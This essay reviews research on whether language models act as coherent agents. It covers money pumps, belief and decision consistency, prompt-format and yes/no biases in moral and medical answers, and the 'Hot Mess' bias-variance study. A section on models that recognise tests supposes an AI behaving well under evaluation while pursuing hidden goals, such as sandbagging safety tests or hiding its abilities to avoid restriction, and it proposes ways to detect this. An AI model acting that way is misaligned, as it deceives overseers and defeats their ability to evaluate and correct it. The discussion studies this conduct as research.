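Goldstein also argues that a model could be coherent within a single conversation. If the context records that the model has chosen A over B and B over C, a capable model can treat "A over C" as the only sensible continuation. He distinguishes the agent of the model, which his argument casts doubt on, from the agent of the context, which could be coherent until the conversation ends. He suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. That would work only if they could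 keep its earlier trades out of its context.

Models that write out their working can avoid the problem in the same way. If the working includes the prices, £12 for A and £30 for C, and the traveller's preference for the cheapest train, "book A" is by far the most probable next step. Prediction and choice by value then lead to the same action, because the text already contains the valuation. Goldstein's claim that next-word prediction cannot be made to choose coherently in general seems too strong for cases like this.

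### Training on outcomes

Developers also train models by reinforcement, rewarding them for good answers or successful actions. Goldstein says in a footnote that reinforcement from human feedback makes no difference to his argument, but it may well, because the best strategy for predicting text differs from the best strategy for earning reward.

Suppose people in the training text choose train C over train A 60% of the time. A model that learns to predict this text does best by giving C a probability of 0.6. Now suppose developers reward it with 1 point each time it books the cheaper train, which is A. If it books A with probability q, its average reward is q, which is highest when q = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model away from the 60/40 split it learned from the text and towards always booking A. If the reward always favours the cheaper of two trains, a fully trained model cannot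 choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of prices would make the chosen train cheaper in all three cases.

Goldstein's argument therefore doesn't carry over directly to a model thoroughly trained on outcomes. It still has some force for choices that the reward doesn't cover. For example, a reward for cheap tickets doesn't train the model to settle which of two hotels is nicer. Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, which preserves some of the old uncertainty. The traveller usually can't tell whether her request resembles the tasks that earned rewards.

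### Whether stated probabilities match decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested coherence directly in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then checked whether a single rational chooser, whatever its values, could have given both answers, allowing for random slips and risk aversion.

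The cases came from real data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and from a paediatric expert's two statistical models of feverish and crying children. The team tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each source, five times each.

One check tests whether a model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model says 30% for each of many patients, some of whom turn out to be ill. If 30% reflects all the information the model is using, it should diagnose the ill patients no more often than the healthy ones. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this check, some only narrowly. In four of them, knowing the true outcome improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1% or not at all. In the worst case, DeepSeek assessing feverish children, knowing the outcome reduced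 the prediction error by 23%. Controlling for the patients' recorded features usually shrank the gap, but it remained significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

A model should also be more likely to diagnose a condition when its stated probability of that condition is higher. When the choice was between yes and no, Yamin and colleagues found significant violations in only one combination of model and condition, Llama on diabetes. They found more when the models could also defer, but none for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

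They also told the models that a different rule would score their probabilities, which should not change what the models believe about the patient. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek moved about as much as they did between repeated runs. Llama's typically moved by about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 between runs. In an earlier experiment, over half of the human subjects failed a similar test.

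The models did worse on pure arithmetic. If a model estimates that a condition affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and that half the patients are older, its overall estimate should be 20%. The models' errors on such totals were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical baseline, and models that did well on the other checks were not reliably better at this one.

Strictly speaking, no rational chooser of the kind Yamin and colleagues describe could have given these answers, though they call the departures mild for many models and tasks. Passing the checks would not have proved rationality either, because a system that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first one.

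### One belief behind many answers

Bryan Wilder, who worked on that study, has since obtained a more favourable result with newer models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers to 16 different prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf.

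Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for yes-or-no decisions. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a model might be told to act if the chance of disease was above 20%, told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1. An agent that maximises its average result should have the same probability threshold for acting in all three cases.

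If z is the belief and P the probability of a "yes", Smolin and Wilder assume that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

with b above zero, so that "yes" becomes more likely as the belief gets stronger. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. In the best models, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also often needed a stronger belief before they would act when the prompt described the decision as a bet, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest models.

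A kidney-risk calculator with a cut-off would pass part of this test, since one number determines all its answers, and few people would call it an agent. But the strongest models remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder applied the fitted formula to a new wording and a new subject, which a calculator could not handle. The result supports ascribing beliefs to these models more than desires, because many of the prompts supplied the goal. The test also involved single decisions, and some evidence suggests that errors become less consistent on long tasks.

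Models are similarly coherent when a decision depends on their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' choices about whether to take on contracts were approximately rational, given the chances of success they had stated.

Smolin and Wilder's work also bears on Goldstein's distinction between the model and the context. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, then drew several probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which line of reasoning the instance had followed. An instance's own answers were generally a better guide to what it would say than another instance's answers, though those also helped.

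### How much coherence an agent needs

A system can be an agent without being ideally rational. Goldstein accepts this, since people's preferences may go in circles too, and he suggests that models might only need to be coherent as often as people are. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, likewise require a belief-like state inside a model to fit the laws of probability at least approximately. They add that coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs.

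Goldstein also argues that when people act irrationally, we can describe them as pursuing their goals with some noise or a few known biases. He thinks we already have a better explanation for a language model's behaviour, which is that its outputs follow its token probabilities.

That explanation is true, but the traveller can't use it to predict her booking, because someone would have to run the model on the booking to learn the token probabilities, and by then there is nothing left to predict. A goal that predicts most of the assistant's bookings can therefore still be the better explanation by Lederman and Mahowald's standard of tractability. Part of Goldstein's objection still holds, because software draws many outputs at random, so even a correct ascription of goals may only let her estimate how likely each action is.

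### What coherence theorems show

Goldstein's argument also conflicts with a common prediction that sufficiently capable AI systems will end up pursuing a single goal. The prediction draws on coherence theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. Some people in AI safety infer that capable systems will come to act this way, because otherwise others could exploit them with money pumps. They therefore expect today's inconsistency to be temporary. Goldstein replies that a next-word predictor could never become consistent in this way. Other critics deny that the theorems support the inference for any system.

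Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. The system that paid 3 to end up where it started maximised its utility perfectly if we assign a value of 1 to the exact sequence of swaps it made and 0 to every other possible history. This description tells us no more than attributing to the lectern a desire to stay put. To get a prediction, we have to say in advance what the utility depends on, such as money or arrival times. Money pumps are still a useful test once we have done so, because if a system wants money, it should not pay to end up where it started.

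The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom Goldstein cites as a critic of the inference, argues that a system can violate the axioms without exposing itself to a sure loss. One axiom, completeness, requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an assistant has no preference between a window seat on the 06.33 and a table seat on the 07.03, and still has none when the window seat becomes £1 cheaper. It can't be indifferent, because then the £1 saving would make it prefer the window seat. A trader might get it to swap the cheaper window seat for the table seat, and then the table seat for the window seat at full price, leaving it £1 worse off. The assistant can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

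That rule also stops the circular money pump, without requiring the system to rank everything on one scale. After swapping A for C, the system refuses to swap C for B, because it has already given up A, which it prefers to B. Shah's and Thornley's objections remove one reason to expect capable systems to have a single goal, but they don't show that such systems will lack one, since training might give them one anyway.

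However, following the rule requires a record of what the system has turned down. A model has that record in its context during a single conversation, but a fresh instance has it only if software passes it on. So ten instances trading for the traveller could each follow the rule and together still lose her money.

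## How far irrelevant features change what models do

A single booking can cost the traveller money if an irrelevant feature affects it, just as a cycle of bad trades can. People who hold the first view of language models might attribute this effect to noise or an unexpected desire. On the second view, the feature may have changed which character is speaking. Sceptics about agency would expect such effects from a system that has learned which text goes together. To choose between these explanations, we need to know which features have an effect and how large it is.

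### A useless key

It is often hard to prove that part of a request is irrelevant, but it is easier with mazes, because software can work out every shortest route. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids one step at a time. They told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step they gave it the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position.

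The experiment ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, at a temperature of 0.7. On the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares), 97.3% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest (15 by 15). More walls also lowered accuracy, from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. We would expect this pattern from a system that is trying to reach the goal and finds some grids harder than others.

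They then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder, and none significantly changed the model's success or accuracy. This suggests that incidental features of the layout had little effect, but the test could miss some habits. For example, a model that favours moving right does better when the goal is on the right and worse when it is on the left. Reflecting a varied set of grids left to right moves the goal to the opposite side in each, so the model's average score may not change. A stricter test would check whether the model's moves rotate or reflect with the grid, although its high accuracy on small grids makes a strong habit of this kind unlikely there.

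In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Since the key is useful only for reaching the goal, this is some of the study's best evidence that the model pursues goals.

When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. But only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up about 2% of the total, and random mistakes would account for some of those.

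Finally, the model had a choice of two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. That isn't a mistake, because the key costs nothing to collect and an agent with no preference between the paths still has to take one of them. But the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as harm caused by the key. With about 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is roughly

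√(0.714 × 0.286 / 100 + 0.755 × 0.245 / 100) ≈ 0.062

or about six percentage points. A gap of four points could easily be chance, and the share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key (76.0% against 74.3%). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the key attracted the model, but little evidence that it made the model fail.

A desire to reach the goal predicts most of what the model did, including fetching the key when there was a door, but it doesn't predict the 17%. Adding a weak desire for keys would be informative if it also predicted how far the model would detour for one, for example one step but not six. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. On the character view, it may be playing a gamer who picks up every key just in case. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they included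 the rule that keys unlock doors even when the grid had no door.

Some of the model's other mistakes may have come from false beliefs about the grid. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This is consistent with an agent that pursues its goal using an inaccurate picture of the grid. However, several moves are often equally good, so many wrong moves would look right by chance even on a poor reconstruction. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than the reconstructed one.

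### Formatting and scoring

In 2023, the punctuation or layout of a question could greatly change a language model's accuracy, though it is hard to see why either should matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the format of prompts that contained a few worked examples, without changing their meaning, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the problem. A format that suited one model was only a weak guide to what suited another, so users could not rely on what they had learned from one model when they switched to the next.

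LLaMA-2 is now very old, and some of the variation may have come from how researchers scored answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using twelve prompt templates with different wordings and answer formats. One common scoring method checks which answer option the model assigns the highest probability, ignoring what it writes. Another looks for exact wording. Either can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in an unexpected form.

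On school science questions, the measured accuracy of the open-weight model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method, depending on the template. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. A carefully written scoring program for mathematics questions gave similarly stable results without a model as judge. Most of the apparent disagreement between stated decisions and actions also came from software that misread free prose.

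Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. This seems right for average scores, but individual answers varied more in their own data. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the science questions under all twelve templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 86% of the questions and mixed for the other 14%, although the model's average accuracy barely changed between templates. Across all six sets, 73% of the sampled questions had the same result under every template, but only 52% of the very hard science questions did.

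A user who asks only once faces a smaller risk than these figures suggest. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing the result, about 73% of questions would still get the same result under all twelve (0.974¹² ≈ 0.73). But the risk is higher on hard questions, where the user is also less likely to notice a wrong answer.

Some large effects remain even with better scoring, and newer models can still show them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether each of 154 contract clauses was a promise not to sue. About half of them were. With a standard prompt that included worked examples, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and was right 53.9% of the time. When the prompt kept only the rule, the clause and the question, the model answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and was right 92.9% of the time.

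More lenient scoring would probably not have helped here, because the model's answers themselves had changed. Worked examples are meant to help, so they are not exactly irrelevant, but they shouldn't make a model say "yes" to nearly everything. This result covers one task and one prompt format, so it shows that such failures still happen but not how common they are. It also shows that a user who tests a model with a single prompt could badly misjudge its ability.

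### Saying no to both questions

Most of the formatting tests used questions with a correct answer. A user who asks for moral advice may have no way to tell that the wording has affected it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied the effect of wording with realistic dilemmas, asking models either to give advice or to answer as a person would. In the first study of an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans.

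404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who would leave the call to help should say "yes" when asked about leaving and "no" when asked about staying. A typical model says "no" to both. The researchers also wrote dilemmas modelled on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and worded each one in two opposite ways. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

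The models also favoured inaction. They chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were, but about half the time when it required them to do something. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Some moral theories treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction might reflect a moral view. Answers that depend on whether "no" means helping or not helping are much harder to defend.

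Moral answers can also vary a lot when the wording stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes asking GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where pulling it diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time, gave no clear answer 26.1% of the time and refused to respond in the remaining 1.7%. The chance that two runs would give the same kind of response was therefore only

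0.415² + 0.307² + 0.261² + 0.017² ≈ 0.33

The reasoning model o1-mini said "yes" 99.2% of the time. A single changed answer from GPT-4o would be almost no evidence about the effect of a new wording, since the change could be random. But random variation can't explain why models tend to answer "no" to both forms of a question, because it wouldn't consistently favour one word.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English, depending on the model. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing only the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements. They conclude that some earlier claims about the moral views of language models are untenable.

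### Where the bias comes from

A model that says "no" when asked whether it approves of an action may object to the action, but it may also favour the word "no" or whichever answer comes last in the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million requests. The study asked models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, and presented each question both with "yes" first and with "no" first.

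Let p₊ be how often the model favours a course when that means saying "yes", and p₋ how often it favours the same course when that means saying "no". If only its moral judgement mattered, the two would be equal, and

b = p₊ − p₋

would be 0. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, b was −0.91 when "yes" came first. In other words, the model favoured the same course 91 percentage points less often when it had to say "yes" to do so. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to the order. Printing "no" first reverses the effect of order, which leaves −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. These figures are a little uncertain because the software could not interpret all of this model's answers.

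Huang also ran the test with the labels A and B, varying which label stood for which verdict, to separate the effect of the word "yes" from a tendency to agree. GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning, had looked almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, with a b of −0.08, not distinguishable from zero. With neutral labels, it strongly favoured the affirmative verdict, by 0.42. It leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed the same action. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out in the first test. A developer who only swapped "approve" for "oppose" and reversed the order of the answers would have missed this model's largest bias.

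All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such bias. Huang tested for several biases in each combination without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few of the small ones are probably due to chance, but the biases of 0.42 and −0.70 are far too large to be. Extended reasoning changed the biases but didn't reliably remove them, though they were all small in Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting.

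The same study also gives good evidence that the models have fairly stable moral opinions. Huang asked them to rate each course of action in 24 ways, varying the scale, its direction and the wording. Each rating came from a separate request, so the model could not make its answers agree by looking back at earlier ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions inferred from different versions of the question typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21. Models also wrote their decisions in their own words, and another model sorted these into categories, which correlated strongly with the ratings (a median of 0.87).

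This supports the first view of language models, since a model can have a stable opinion that a yes-or-no question fails to bring out. But that opinion is not much help to someone who relies on the model's answer in that format, for example when software needs a "yes" or "no" before it sends a payment.

### Close decisions are the most exposed

Huang uses a simple formula to describe how an irrelevant pull combines with an opinion:

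P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

P is the probability that the model favours a course of action. The model's opinion of that course is θ, from −1 to 1, and m is the strength of the pull from irrelevant features, positive when the pull is towards the course and negative when it is away from it. A small s means that the model switches sharply from one answer to the other as its opinion changes.

Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. If the model slightly favours the course, with θ at 0.1, the wording moves P from 0.88 to 0.27, which reverses the usual answer. The wording matters much less if the model strongly favours the course. With θ at 0.9, P only moves from nearly 1 to 0.95. The order of the options had the same kind of effect on GPT-4o's choices between money and a car.

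For many tasks this is reassuring. If two trains cost almost the same and arrive at almost the same time, it hardly matters which one the assistant picks. But a question can be close for the model and still be very important to the person asking, such as a patient whose symptoms are on the borderline between resting at home and going to hospital.

### Typing errors, tone and medical advice

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a patient's message changes the advice a model gives. The researchers used 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on the patient's sex. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each message three times at a temperature of 0.7. Software recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician,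 or get some further clinical resource.

The researchers made nine changes to the messages, such as adding typing errors and extra spaces, swapping the patient's gender, and rewriting the text in more uncertain or more colourful language. They compared how much the advice changed with how much it varied between repeated runs of the original message. The table gives the increase over those repeated runs, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home.

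| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, but it is also the least clearly irrelevant change. A language model, Llama-3-8B, did the rewriting, and a more dramatic message can make the same symptom sound worse or less believable. Gourabathina and colleagues also cite research linking patients' tone to the care they receive from people. Simple text rules added the typing errors and spaces and changed the capitals, which is very unlikely to affect the medical content. The increases of about five to seven points from these changes are therefore more reliable evidence that irrelevant features matter.

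After every change in the table, the models also more often switched wrongly to advising patients to manage at home. The exact rates are uncertain because clinicians had provided reference answers for only part of the data and Llama-3-8B did the sorting. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. If this difference holds up, a woman could face a higher risk of wrong advice than a man with the same illness and the same untidy message.

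In a separate test, the researchers measured whether models named the right condition in 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. Accuracy fell by about seven points on average after changes such as typing errors and extra spaces, both when the model read a written case and when it talked with a simulated patient. In the advice experiment, overall accuracy had stayed steady while individual answers changed, as with the science questions.

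GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, but Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *This Treatment Works, Right?*. They gave each model summaries of clinical trials and asked, for example, either "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" The evidence was the same each time, so the model's conclusion about what the trials showed should not have depended on how the question was phrased. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether two answers drew the same conclusion.

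When a model answered the same positively framed question twice, its answers agreed 76.2% of the time on average. When one question was framed positively and the other negatively, they agreed 72.0% of the time. The framing effect was statistically clear, but it added only about four points to the 24% disagreement found when the same question was repeated. Some of that 24% may come from the judge, which reduced each answer to "higher", "lower", "same" or "uncertain". The rest is variation between runs. A user could reduce that variation, but not the framing effect, by repeating the question.

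Framing mattered more when the simulated patient kept expressing the same attitude towards the treatment. In the positive version of a four-turn conversation, the patient asked how effective the treatment was, mentioned a friend and online testimonials, concluded that it was safe, and thanked the model for recommending it. In the negative version, the patient took the opposite attitude throughout. Agreement between the two versions was 70.7%, compared with 78.4% between two runs of the positive version. The gap generally widened as the conversation went on in most models, but not in GPT-5.1.

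Asking in technical or plain language, such as "uterine carcinosarcoma" or "womb cancer", made no significant difference to how consistently models answered. Yun and colleagues suggest that the trial summaries may have helped, since both wordings referred to the same documents. Wording may matter more when a patient asks without any documents.

These results partly fit the character view. Someone who asks whether a treatment doesn't work seems to expect bad news, and an agreeable character might provide it. A goal of pleasing the user would predict much the same. Neither explains why extra spaces would lead a model to send a patient home. An association between untidy text and some kinds of answer seems a more likely explanation, although the model could conceivably be playing a careful clerk who becomes careless when a message looks careless.

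### When a model takes the situation for a test

If an assistant only wants to get the traveller the cheapest suitable train, it should book the same one whether or not the booking is a test, because that doesn't change which train is cheapest. But if it secretly wants to earn commission, it has a reason to book cheap tickets in tests and expensive ones for customers, since the developer may retrain it if it books expensive tickets in a test. This behaviour looks inconsistent if we assume the assistant wants to find the cheapest train, but it is a coherent way to earn commission.

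A system with goals its developers did not intend might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so serves those goals. Arghal and colleagues give this possibility as a reason to examine models' internals as well as their behaviour.

However, behaving differently in tests doesn't establish that a model has a strategy. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests more often when it judges that a situation is a test. A strategic agent might do this to avoid being retrained. On the character view, text that resembles an exam may lead the model to play someone who is on their best behaviour but has no plan beyond the exam. The model may also have learned from text in which careful answers usually followed exam-like wording. A model might even behave worse in a test because it treats the scenario as fiction in which no one can get hurt.

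These explanations make different predictions when the kind of test changes. An agent that wants to avoid restrictions should do well on a test of honesty but badly on a test of dangerous skills, where a high score might lead the developer to restrict it. A conscientious exam-taker should try to do well on both. Researchers can also tell the model in one version of a test that a high score will lead to wider release, and in another that it will lead to tighter control. If exam-like wording alone explains the behaviour, the model should behave much the same in both versions.

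Even that test needs care, because the statement about consequences might itself bring out a different character. A prompt about AI systems losing their freedom, for example, may lead the network to imitate stories in which an AI hides its abilities. It would help to express the same consequence in many wordings and formats. If the model's behaviour follows the consequence through all of them, that is evidence of strategy, so greater consistency would be more worrying here. An effect of wording or character is more likely if the behaviour varies with the wording while the consequence stays the same.

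Looking inside a model might show whether it represents the situation as a test, but not necessarily whether this affects what it does. In the grid experiment, the researchers could read information about the goal's position from individual layers of the network. When they replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. It changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once.

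Good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model can recognise tests. If a thousand trial bookings all look like trials, the model could book the right train every time and still handle a real traveller's request differently. To check, the developer would need trials that the model cannot tell apart from real bookings, or records of what it did for customers.

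## Whether inconsistency shrinks as models improve

Developers replace their models every few months, so a habit that a user discovers in one may be gone from the next. If each new model behaves more consistently than the last, the difficulty of relying on them may largely disappear. Some evidence suggests that this is happening. In *Utility Engineering* the largest models had the fewest circular preferences, and Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models were the most predictable. But those tests involved single choices. The evidence from longer tasks is less encouraging, and researchers disagree about what it means.

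### Repeated mistakes and scattered ones

When an assistant buys the wrong ticket, it may have made a mistake that it would make every time, or one that it would usually avoid. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these possibilities by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

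error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The measure of inconsistency for a set of questions is the sum of the variance on every question, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes in every run, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from differences between runs.

The arithmetic is simplest for coding tasks, where software runs tests on the model's code and scores each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the error, measured as the average squared distance from a pass, is 1 − p. This is the sum of bias², which is (1 − p)², and variance, which is p(1 − p). A test that the code passes in 80% of runs therefore has a bias² of 0.04, a variance of 0.16 and a total error of 0.2, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 0.8. A test that the code never passes has an error of 1, all of it from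 bias.

For multiple-choice questions, the main results use cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in another. The average error is about 0.40. To find the average answer, we take the geometric mean of each option's probabilities and rescale the means to add up to 1, which gives the right option 0.75. The error of that answer, −ln(0.75) or about 0.29, serves as bias². The remaining 0.11 is variance, so error-incoherence is about 0.28. Hägele and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other definitions of error and got similar patterns.

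The measured variance depends on what changes between runs. In the coding tasks, only the random draws changed. In the two sets of exam questions, each sample also came with a different random selection of worked examples, so some of the variance reflects sensitivity to context. The effect of a feature that stays fixed counts as bias instead, as when a booking site's date format always makes an assistant choose Saturday. Low error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that irrelevant features have little effect.

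Because error-incoherence is a share, it can also rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a new model replaces an old one, with these results:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Bias² | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The new model's variance is 70% lower and its bias² is 90% lower, so variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error. The new model is preferable, even though it scores worse on error-incoherence.

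### Longer work, more scattered errors

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), a general-knowledge exam (MMLU), bug reports from real software projects (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question.

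The researchers sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by how long a model typically reasoned about them or, for coding tasks, how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or number of actions in every setting. Safety questions without answer options had no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the meaning of the replies varied. This also rose with longer reasoning. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer to one question about disconnection in nearly every sample.

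Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. So if an assistant takes unusually long over a routine booking, there is some reason to suspect that another attempt would have ended differently.

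When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, performance improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so reasoning for longer doesn't necessarily make a model less consistent. A long run may be partly a symptom, since a model that has lost track of the problem will reason for longer and is also more likely to reach a different result each time. The researchers suggest that small variations accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them, but they didn't test this or any other mechanism.

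### Larger models and averaged answers

The team tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. Their error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions and so made up a growing share of the error. On the science questions, the relation between reasoning length and error-incoherence was almost the same at every model size, which suggests that length matters more than size.

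Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in a more artificial experiment. They trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let each network take its own steps from a new starting point. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point on average, and their bias fell faster with size than their variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

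The paper also includes a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations for intelligence and for coherence. The more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent another group tended to judge it. The survey measured opinions, and its question about coherence was ambiguous. A commenter on LessWrong points out that it combined having one simple goal with not undermining oneself. A thermostat is more coherent than Google by the first standard, but most people would trust Google with more work.

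Averaging several answers is a more practical way to reduce variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of E. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, and bias stayed the same. For the old model in the table above, averaging four answers would cut variance from 0.03 to 0.0075 and total error from 0.04 to 0.0175. Averaging thirty would cut total error to 0.011, but no amount of averaging could bring it below 0.01. Majority voting has the same limit when a hidden feature causes the error. Averaging also works only when a task can be repeated before committing to a result, so an assistant could use it on draft bookings but not on tickets it has already paid for.

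### The dispute over the "hot mess"

The original version of the paper called its measure simply "incoherence", which contributed to a dispute. RobertM (2026) objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the word suggests a system that works against itself, while the measure is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, yet it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent.

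RobertM also thinks the paper overstates the importance of its results on model size. In most experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased in larger models. With Google's Gemma 3, which comes in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 are noise. In the artificial experiment, the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else, so their bias has little to do with pursuing a wrong goal.

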